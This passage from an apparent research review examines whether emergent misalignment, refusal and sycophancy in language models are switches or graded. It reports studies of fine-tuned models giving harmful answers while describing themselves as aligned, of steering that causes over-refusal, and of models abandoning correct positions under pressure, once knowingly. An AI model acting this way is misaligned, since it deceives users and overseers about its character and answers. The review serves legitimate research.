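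Data format had a large effect even when the content was the same. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the insecure-code direction raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. This would not happen if all emergent misalignment shared a single direction.

Much of the other evidence for convergence comes only from models trained on advice. Haseeb and Tahir found that three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, ranked among the five most important in all three of their models. Replacing each model's top five heads with their original versions cut misalignment from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 39% to 23% in the medical one. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between the activation shifts in three fine-tuned models, compared with 0.11 for random ones. Both studies compared models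 trained on medical, financial and sports advice, which have much the same format. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona in models trained on code as well as advice, but the code model had the most distinctive combination of features.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. Test questions further from the training data, as measured in the original model's activations, tended to get less evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment was usually highest when the test involved the same task as the training. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring was more misaligned when tutoring, across subjects, than one trained on harmful critiques. The shift in log-odds therefore seems to be larger for questions that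 resemble the training data, rather than constant.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a general evil persona, because misalignment in models they only prompted to be evil had almost no correlation with distance from the training data, −0.08 on average. But that average combines a correlation of +0.69 in Gemma with one of −0.66 in Olmo, and Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning was almost the same, at −0.65. The results show that misalignment from a prompted persona needn't follow distance from the training data, but they don't show that prompted and fine-tuned misalignment always differ.

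### Sudden or gradual change during training

A persona that switches on might also appear suddenly during training. Edward Turner and colleagues reported something like this in 2025, using the smallest form of LoRA. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), their models learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the change was visible in the weights and in how misalignment responded to scaling the learned weights. A sudden change in training is only indirect evidence for discrete modes, because a model could also quickly learn to have a slightly worse character.

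Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce the transition reliably. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also in the reverse order. The direction of the added weights changed sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment did not change with it. Later phases had many smaller peaks, whether the model was becoming better or worse.

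Rao and colleagues found that the apparent stability of the aligned state was at least partly an effect of answer length. In their first results, forty examples of safe advice removed most of the misalignment, and further risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

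This makes other findings about how easily models recover harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. This quick recovery counts against a deep basin of attraction around the bad persona, but it is weak evidence unless the good and bad examples match in style.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual change. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose as the training error fell, roughly in line with the fall in the error's logarithm. They also tried several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and found none that learned the narrow task equally well with much less broad misalignment. These results are averages over questions, so misalignment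 could still have changed suddenly on individual questions. Still, together with the results from Rao and colleagues, they suggest that abrupt transitions are a feature of particular set-ups rather than of emergent misalignment in general.

### One villain or several

Even if fine-tuning activates a persona, it may not activate the same one in every model. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets and compared what the models did with how they described themselves. They gave each model 350 questions designed to bring out harmful answers. In 150 trials, they also showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. In the table, "Harmful answers" means the share of questions on which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

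| Training data | Harmful answers | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also differed in which answers they identified as their own. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the financial model one of its harmful answers next to an alternative, it chose its own 99% of the time. The insecure-code model chose its own harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its own harmless ones 97% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues call models like the financial one coherent personas and models like the insecure-code one inverted personas.

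This is good evidence against a single persona that always combines harmful advice with an honest description of itself. It is weaker evidence that the inverted models have no coherent persona, because a harmful persona that lied about itself would also claim to be aligned and disown its worst answers. The self-ratings don't quite fit a persona that lies consistently, though. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original model rated itself 0.04. Weckauff and colleagues also found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were nearly perpendicular in every model, so one could change without the other.

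Models differ in more than how they describe themselves. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark of 3,202 items that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. It leaves out items from a model's own training domain. They tested eight open-weight models with 13 harmful training datasets, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the test questions alone were not producing it.

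Models whose overall rates were within five percentage points of each other could have very different combinations of the eight behaviours. If fine-tuning always switched on the same persona, and models differed only in how often it appeared, those combinations should have been similar. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences could come from chance in training. Some could also come from the base models, since the same persona might behave differently in Llama and Qwen.

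The features Wang and colleagues found suggest how such differences might arise. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature did reduce accuracy. Different datasets activated different combinations of these features, and no fine-tuned model behaved exactly like a model steered with a single feature. In Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues found three features that produced quite different villains in response to the same prompt: one villain demanded worship, another preached rigid morals about gender, and the third tried to rally a mass movement. Emergent misalignment therefore looks more like several bad characters with overlapping traits than one character that is either present or absent.

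### Role-play and what the model treats as true

When models played historical figures, their internal separation of true from false barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues ran the same kind of test on emergently misaligned models and got different results. They trained Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B on bad medical advice and also used an existing misaligned version of Qwen 2.5 14B. For each model, they trained a new probe and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

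The table compares three ways of training the Llama model. Open Character Training is a more intensive method that starts from a written description of a character's voice and worldview and includes training on the character's reflections about itself. Sturgeon and colleagues tested how firmly the models held the false claims by writing a claim into the model's own reply, then responding that many experts disagreed.

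| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written as a historical figure | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them. Neutral falsehoods hardly moved. Training on bad medical advice therefore selectively changed how the model represented claims about history that were not in its training data. Training on the same number of examples of a historical character had a smaller effect, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

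The same Llama model gave misaligned answers to open questions only 6% of the time. Once claims were in its reply, it defended 56% of the false ones but only 35% of the true ones, so it was not simply defending whatever it had already said. A villain mode that rarely starts but tends to continue would fit this pattern. The pattern could also fit a broad change in which claims the model treats as plausible, if a false claim already in the reply prompts misaligned answers more strongly than most ordinary questions do.

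The comparison with role-play is imperfect because the false claims, such as denying an atrocity and believing in the ether, are not equally plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. Open Character Training also shows that deliberately training a model in a character can make it defend false claims as much as training on bad medical advice does, with less than half the shift in the probe. It is therefore hard to treat playing a part and changing one's view of the world as two separate states in these models. In a further test on Llama, the shift was larger the more strongly the researchers had brought out the misalignment.

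## Refusal

Models usually either answer a request or refuse it, so refusal looks more like a switch than any persona does. Its internal mechanism also seemed simple at first. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Removing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

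Refusal could vary continuously even if a single direction controls it, because a model's activations can lie anywhere along that direction. Later work has mostly contradicted the idea that all refusals are the same kind of event, which a single direction would suggest.

### Several directions

In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions can each control refusal. They describe these directions as forming cones. A cone contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones. Also in 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

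Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also studied refusals unrelated to safety. They sorted prompts from four benchmarks into 11 categories. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests the model is unable to fulfil, questions that treat it as human, and requests too vague to answer. For each category, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on prompts that call for a refusal.

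In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

The directions also led to different kinds of refusal. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for questions that treat it as human replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. With the direction for crimes, it replied that stealing is not right. In a sample of 25 responses from Gemma, all cited the model's own limits under the first direction, and 88% cited safety or ethics under the second. The separation was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where safety was the most common reason even under the first direction.

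Removing one safety direction from Gemma eliminated at least 85% of refusals in every safety category. In the four other categories, 34% to 45% of refusals remained, so this direction does not control all refusals.

The directions still have a lot in common. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found a core of features shared by all 11 categories, and other features specific to a subject or style. Almost 90% of each category's top 1,000 features were shared by all 11, though lists that long probably include many features that barely distinguish refusals from answers.

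### Refusal at different steering strengths

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma with each direction at several strengths, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts the model refused, for six of the directions.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified professional advice (safety) | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
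| Help with crimes (safety) | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| General safety | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 22% | 40% | 71% | 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

Over-refusal rises steeply for the safety directions and reaches its maximum by about strength 60. It rises more slowly for the capability and underspecification directions. At strength 30, over-refusal was between 56% and 82% for all the safety directions and between 38% and 40% for the rest. At strength 100, it was between 88% and 100% for every direction.

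At strength 100, all 11 directions make the model refuse almost everything. This doesn't show that they all flip the same switch, because very different curves look alike once they flatten out near 100%. Suppose the log-odds of refusing start at −3, and one direction adds 0.05 per unit of strength while another adds 0.15. At strength 30, the refusal rates are 18% and 82%. At strength 100, they are 88% and nearly 100%, although the second direction still adds three times as much to the log-odds per unit of strength.

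Strong steering also hides the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. At strength 10, Gemma refused 89% to 97% of the harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of the harmless ones. At strength 100, the gap had almost disappeared. The prompt and the steering both affect the odds of refusal, but the prompt's effect is visible only when steering is moderate.

For questions with no definite answer, the log-odds of over-refusal rise by about 0.43 per ten units of strength from 10 to 60, and by about 0.33 from 60 to 100. This is close to the straight line in Bigelow and colleagues' equation for steering. The other curves are less regular. Each curve averages over 100 prompts, so single prompts could have sharp thresholds.

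The shape of the curves below strength 10 is uncertain because Gemma's unsteered refusal rate for harmless prompts was probably below the 50% that Joad and colleagues give. They put the unsteered rates at 50% because they chose half of the prompts in each group from those the model had previously refused. But if Gemma had started at 50%, a small push towards refusal would have made it refuse far fewer harmless prompts. Their Llama results also suggest a lower starting point, since the unsteered model refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones.

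### Dose effects in eight models

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured dose effects in eight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They built their direction from single words instead of whole requests. To each of 96 prompts they appended 24 harm-related words, such as "bomb", and then a neutral partner for each word, such as "garden". For every prompt p and word pair w, they took the difference between the two activations just before the reply and split it into four parts:

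D(p,w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p,w)

Here μ is the average shift over all combinations, A(p) is the adjustment for the prompt, B(w) is the adjustment for the word, and I(p,w) is the remainder. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences and B(w) for 15%. The shifts for 21 of the 24 words had a similarity to μ between 0.82 and 0.96, so different alarming words shift the model in much the same direction.

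Adding 1.5 times μ to the activations raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting the same amount after a harm-related word was appended lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. In every model, half the amount had a smaller effect in the same direction. Random vectors of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points.

Individual words also had graded effects. Zhang and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of words by how far each one moved Qwen3.5-4B along the direction, then tested 40 of them on new prompts that the model refused about half the time. The change in refusal rate rose at each of the seven steps from the lowest-ranked group of words to the highest, going from −16.5 points to +36.7. In the other models, it rose at five to seven of the seven steps.

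A steady rise is limited evidence for blending, because a step function also never falls and averaging can hide sharp thresholds. The refusal rate is also easiest to change for prompts that the model refuses half the time, since the S-shaped curve is steepest there. The judge labelled each response as a refusal or not, so the results measure the probability of refusal and cannot show whether any response was partly a refusal.

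Some of the effect may also come from the model understanding the request differently. Zhang and colleagues appended the ten highest-ranked words from a similar table to prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and refusal rose by 37 points. In 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the appended word as part of what the user wanted, so it was often refusing what looked like a different request.

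### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions when they do not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might contain a request for the phone number of a person who does not exist, a request for a real private individual's number, and a near-copy of each that the model could properly answer. For each type of refusal, the difference between the refused prompts and their answerable copies gave a direction.

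In six models, the similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Joad and colleagues found much lower similarities in Gemma, from 0.13 to 0.31, between the general safety direction and the four non-safety directions. Some of the gap is probably due to matching the topic and wording, and some to reporting the layer with the highest similarity.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between the two. For unit vectors with cosine similarity s, this projection is always √((1 + s)/2), which is 0.71 even when the vectors are perpendicular. The reported projections therefore add no evidence beyond the similarity itself.

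Their probe test is more informative. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from answerable prompts also separated knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, about the same as on safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. It seems that the safety probe relied on something common to both types, while the knowledge probe relied more on something specific to knowledge refusals, perhaps the unfamiliarity of a name.

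Son and colleagues call the process "commit-then-specify", in which the model first commits to refusing and later layers determine the grounds. The gap between the two probes was already present in the early layers, which is some evidence against this order. The shared component is consistent with a general tendency to refuse, but the two types of refusal seem to differ before any commitment to refuse is complete.

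### Asking the same question again

The steering results are averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether a model responds consistently to a particular prompt. Testing that requires sampling several responses to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled 20 responses to each. A judging model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Most prompts received the same label all 20 times. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% received more than one label, and for 6.7% to 12.0% fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed.

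These figures depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts whose responses received more than one label was 5.1% at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token, and 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen combined five responses at each of four temperatures, so the totals probably understate the variation at temperature 1. Some of the variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical responses different labels.

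Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran a similar check on production models. Jordan took prompts that existing benchmarks treat as benign or merely controversial, kept those that a model had refused once, and submitted each prompt four more times. The table shows how many prompts received at least one refusal and at least one response that was not a refusal.

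| Model | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% |

Four samples per prompt are too few to detect many mixed prompts. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, four samples will include both outcomes only about a third of the time. The results also depend on how the researcher treats responses when the two judges disagree. Under the loosest rule, the shares rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan warns against using the figures to rank the models.

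Repeated sampling can also show whether a model's internal state varies with its refusal rate. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity ten times each. They grouped the questions by whether the model never refused, refused one to five times, or refused more often. The similarity between the activations and the refusal direction rose with each group. It was about 0.11 for the most-refused group, compared with 0.03 for benign questions and 0.34 for a reference set of harmful ones. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

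Questions that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers have a consistent intermediate position, which they should not have if refusal were an internal switch that was fully on or off before the reply began. The activations come from before any sampling, so each prompt gives one state, however many different replies follow. In Llama at least, this state appears to set the probability of refusal, and sampling then determines whether the model refuses. However, these positions are group averages, and the spread within each group could still be uneven.

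When Epifantsev and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, the model almost never refused, and the similarity fell to about 0.035. A refusal rate therefore depends on the format as well as the question, and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse in conversation.

A study can also exclude the middle range before its analysis starts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled 25 responses to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. It then extracted refusal directions from the activations using only prompts for which at least 80% of responses were clear refusals or at least 80% were clear compliance. As with persona vectors, a direction built from two extremes cannot show whether anything lies between them.

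### Partly compliant answers

A model that refuses outright half the time and answers fully the other half shows a mixture of modes. A response that declines one part of a request and helps with another is closer to a blend, and a model can produce this kind of response even if its answers barely vary.

Larsen's three labels allow a rough separation of partial answers from switches between refusal and compliance. On average, 24.9% of harmful prompts received more than one label. This fell to 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal and to 17.8% when it counted as compliance. Under either rule, the share of prompts with less than 80% agreement fell from 10.2% to about 5%, so about half of the apparent inconsistency involved partial answers.

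Some models also gave partial answers more often than they complied fully. Gemma-3-12B refused 78.5% of the time, gave partial answers 14.4% and complied fully about 7%. If a model only switched between refusing outright and answering fully, it would give almost no partial answers.

Larger models also give partial answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design, changing only the target, from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous organism. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. On the most sensitive targets, nine of 18 frontier models tended to hedge but still help, a behaviour that a benchmark recording only refusal or compliance would miss.

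People also disagree about such responses. Three members of Joad's team labelled 450 responses as refusals or non-refusals and disagreed on about 11%. In one of these, a user asked how to annihilate bed bugs, and the model said it could not give specific pest-control advice but offered general information. The automatic judge labelled it a refusal. Zhang and colleagues likewise counted a refusal followed by the requested content as a refusal. Labelling such mixed responses as simply refusals or non-refusals makes the behaviour look more switch-like than it is.

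Cautious partial help could be a third mode if these responses had a stable form and few responses fell between them and full answers. The three-way labels are too coarse to test this, because "partial" covers everything from a single general remark to a nearly complete answer.

### How far training makes refusal all-or-nothing

Some all-or-nothing refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the language model. On 7,664 test prompts, Jordan found that the classifier blocked 794 requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which they take as a sign of a few standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. A classifier is designed to either block a request or let it through, so its blocks are not evidence about whether the model's own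 behaviour is discrete.

A model's refusals may be abrupt partly because developers trained it that way. Traditional refusal training teaches a model to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced an alternative called safe-completion training, which focuses on the safety of the output and rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within that limit. If a user asks about a subject with both legitimate and dangerous uses, the model can explain the general science and leave out the operational details.

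Under this method, a partial answer is the intended result. If the method works as described, language models don't need a sharp line between refusing and answering. The line would partly result from training examples that included only two kinds of response, much as the gaps between some personas may exist because the data lacks people with mixed views.

Jordan's results for GPT-5.6 Sol would fit a model that gives many partial answers but rarely alternates between refusing and complying. The share of its prompts with mixed results ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending mostly on how Jordan counted borderline responses. But the other models' shares also rose sharply under the loosest counting rule, and Jordan did not compare training methods.

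A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one with traditional refusals and one with safe completions, and sample each many times on the same borderline prompts. A judge would score how much usable help each response gave. If training creates the all-or-nothing pattern, scores for the copy trained with traditional refusals should form two clusters, and scores for the copy trained with safe completions should form one cluster in between.

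## Sycophancy

Sycophancy, like refusal, covers several behaviours. A sycophantic model may agree with a user's false claim, praise the user more than their work deserves, or abandon a correct answer because the user keeps objecting. Experiments suggest that these behaviours are largely separate and that each can vary in degree. If a model had a single sycophantic mode, all three should rise and fall together.

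### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built a dataset that varies agreement and praise independently. In a typical item, the user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The response agrees or disagrees, with or without calling the user brilliant. Agreeing with a false claim counts as sycophantic agreement, and agreeing with a true one counts as genuine agreement. They used only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when the user gave no opinion, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the false answers.

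The direction for each behaviour was the mean activation of responses that showed it minus the mean activation of all other responses. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.07. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 to both throughout.

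They then steered with each direction. The table gives the average effect over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
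| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence against a single sycophantic mode, but it does not require a direction dedicated to sycophantic agreement. Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the answer is true. Suppose the model represents agreement along one direction and truth along another, perpendicular to it. Let a be the distance between agreeing and disagreeing responses, and t the distance between true and false ones. If the four combinations are equally common, the similarity between the two agreement directions is

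(a² − t²) / (a² + t²).

If the early layers represent agreement but not yet truth, t is close to 0 and the similarity is close to 1. When t equals a, the similarity is 0. This account would also explain the selective steering. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement would push the model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. These pushes would reinforce each other when the user's claim is false and cancel out when it is true. Sycophantic agreement could therefore be a combination of two more general tendencies.

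The effects were smaller on harder questions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time without steering, and strong steering moved this only to 52.7% in one direction and 45.3% in the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only three behaviours, used only linear methods, and had no natural benchmark for praise. They also explain that a single sycophancy vector, such as the persona vector for that trait, can still work because a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture.

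### Sycophancy as a combination of personality traits

In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) instead break sycophancy into personality traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits, each divided into narrower ones. They hypothesise that flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness makes a model agree to keep the peace, especially with emotional statements, and that social self-esteem plus patience minus modesty produces strategic flattery. If they are right, adding the trait vectors should create the matching kind of sycophancy, and removing them should reduce it.

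Jain and colleagues have not yet run those tests. They report only cosine similarities between a sycophancy vector and the six broad trait vectors in four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality, although several of the proposed combinations use narrower traits from those three groups. Sycophancy was also similar to honesty-humility. They suggest that modesty amplifies sycophancy, but their proposed combination for strategic flattery subtracts modesty.

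A similarity to extraversion could also arise simply because extraverted and sycophantic text are both enthusiastic. The proposal is compatible with agreement and praise being separate, since different combinations could produce each. However, the similarities are not yet evidence that any combination produces sycophancy.

### Giving way under repeated pressure

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which records the turn at which a model first abandons the expected position in a five-turn conversation and how many times it changes sides. In debates where the user only repeated that they disagreed, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct held its assigned position for 4.90 turns on average and changed sides 0.02 times. The 7-billion-parameter version held for 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times. A model that fell into a sycophantic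 basin of attraction would change sides once and stay there, so the smaller model's repeated reversals suggest instability instead.

Five turns are too few to test recent models for sycophancy. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had another model play a mistaken user who made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. Each conversation began with one of 200 questions, of which 100 contained a false assumption and 100 contained a stereotype. A judging model scored each reply from 4 (firmly holding the correct position) to 0 (collapse, defined as asserting the false belief as a general truth). The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by a given turn.

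| Model | False assumption, turn 5 | False assumption, turn 10 | False assumption, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model missed the error from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own results.

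Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed at a lower rate in the later turns of the false-assumption conversations. Of the 58 conversations in which it had not collapsed by turn 5, 20 collapsed by turn 10, but of the 28 that lasted beyond turn 20, only 2 collapsed in the final five turns. The steady rise in these totals therefore does not mean that the model's position eroded steadily in each conversation. If the pressure had worn the model down at a similar pace in all of them, the longest conversations should have been the closest to collapse. The questions probably differed, and the ones left at the end were those on which the model was hard to move. Gemini's collapse rate did rise at first, with 42 of its 49 remaining conversations collapsing between turns 6 and 10.

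The judge's scores are more informative about what happens before a collapse. Across the four models above and two small Olmo models, the score fell on 4,124 turns, but at most 770 conversations ended in collapse. So more than 80% of the falls were partial, as when a model kept its general position but made a concession. Models sometimes recovered afterwards. We would expect these intermediate replies if models give way by degrees.

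When a model collapsed in its reply, its written reasoning often still contained the correct position. In the collapses over false assumptions whose reasoning Tang and colleagues examined, the correct position still appeared in 83% of the reasoning from Gemini and DeepSeek and in 50% of the reasoning from Claude. In one conversation, DeepSeek correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, then agreed at turn 12 that the lights weigh the cars. In its reasoning at that turn, DeepSeek described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but the reply didn't include one.

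### Different kinds of pressure

Models that give way to one kind of pressure do not necessarily give way to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same answers with and without a line of pushback to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 short moral stories, a user who stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that gave no verdict raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposite verdict. Across ten models, the rankings for the two kinds of pressure had an average correlation of about zero.

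Some of the effect of a stated opinion may have little to do with pleasing the user. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted a wrong answer six times into prompts for six small models, without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4%. Hu and Qu distinguish the effect of unattributed repetition from sycophancy, but a benchmark in which the user repeats a wrong answer could easily count both as sycophancy.

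A change of answer can also be a correction. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that a stated opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points, largely because it redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Counting every changed answer as sycophancy, whether or not the original was correct, would include Sonnet's corrections.

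### Whether confidence falls first

If a model gives in to persuasion gradually, its confidence should fall before its answer changes. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six older or smaller models yes-or-no questions, then applied several rounds of persuasion while asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5. In cases where the answer eventually changed, confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell with each round, whereas it stayed high when the answer held. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, had little chance to show a gradual fall, because 82.5% of its answer changes came in the first round of persuasion.

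This is the most direct evidence for a gradual change, but asking for confidence made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's resistance by 18.7 points on average. The falling scores are also averages over many questions, so sharp drops on individual questions at different rounds could produce the same slope.

Other measures of confidence behave differently. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four of them on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B.

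| Measure | Change after the user's second message |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | Fell, even when accuracy was flat or rising |
| Probability of the words in its answer | Often rose |
| Probe trained to recognise correct first answers | Rose both when the answer stayed wrong and when it became correct |
| Probability it gives to its own answer being true | Barely moved, except when the user argued for a wrong answer |

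In that exceptional case, the average fall was about 0.26, but 0.85 when the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one. If the second rating was of the new answer, as the definition implies, the model switched to an answer it rated as probably false. This would fit the collapses in which the correct position remained in the model's reasoning. But Hu and Qu measured the probability of each multiple-choice option and found that models were usually confident in their new wrong answers. A model can therefore look certain or doubtful after a reversal, depending on the measure.

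Tran's result also means that confidence in the persuasion experiment may have fallen partly because of the length of the conversation. Length alone cannot explain the drop, though, because confidence stayed high when the models kept their answers.

Low confidence is at best a rough predictor of when a model will change its answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the lowest-confidence third of correct answers changed most often, but still only 9.3% of the time. Tang and colleagues found that drops in their position score did not reliably predict collapse either.

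### What a yes-or-no measure hides

A yes-or-no measure can make a gradual change look like a sudden switch. For example, the probability a model gives to the correct answer might fall from 0.95 to 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and then 0.45 over successive messages. If the researcher records only the more probable answer, the first four results are identical and the fifth is a reversal, even though the first and last drops are the same size. Huang and colleagues recorded answers this way. Publishing the probabilities for each question would show whether the change was gradual.

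The same pressure can also have very different effects depending on how consistently the model gave its answer beforehand. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on each moral story 21 times before applying any pressure. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changing its verdict rose by 91.7 points on the ten stories where at least 4 of the 21 verdicts had disagreed with the rest, and by 17.5 points on stories where all 21 had agreed.

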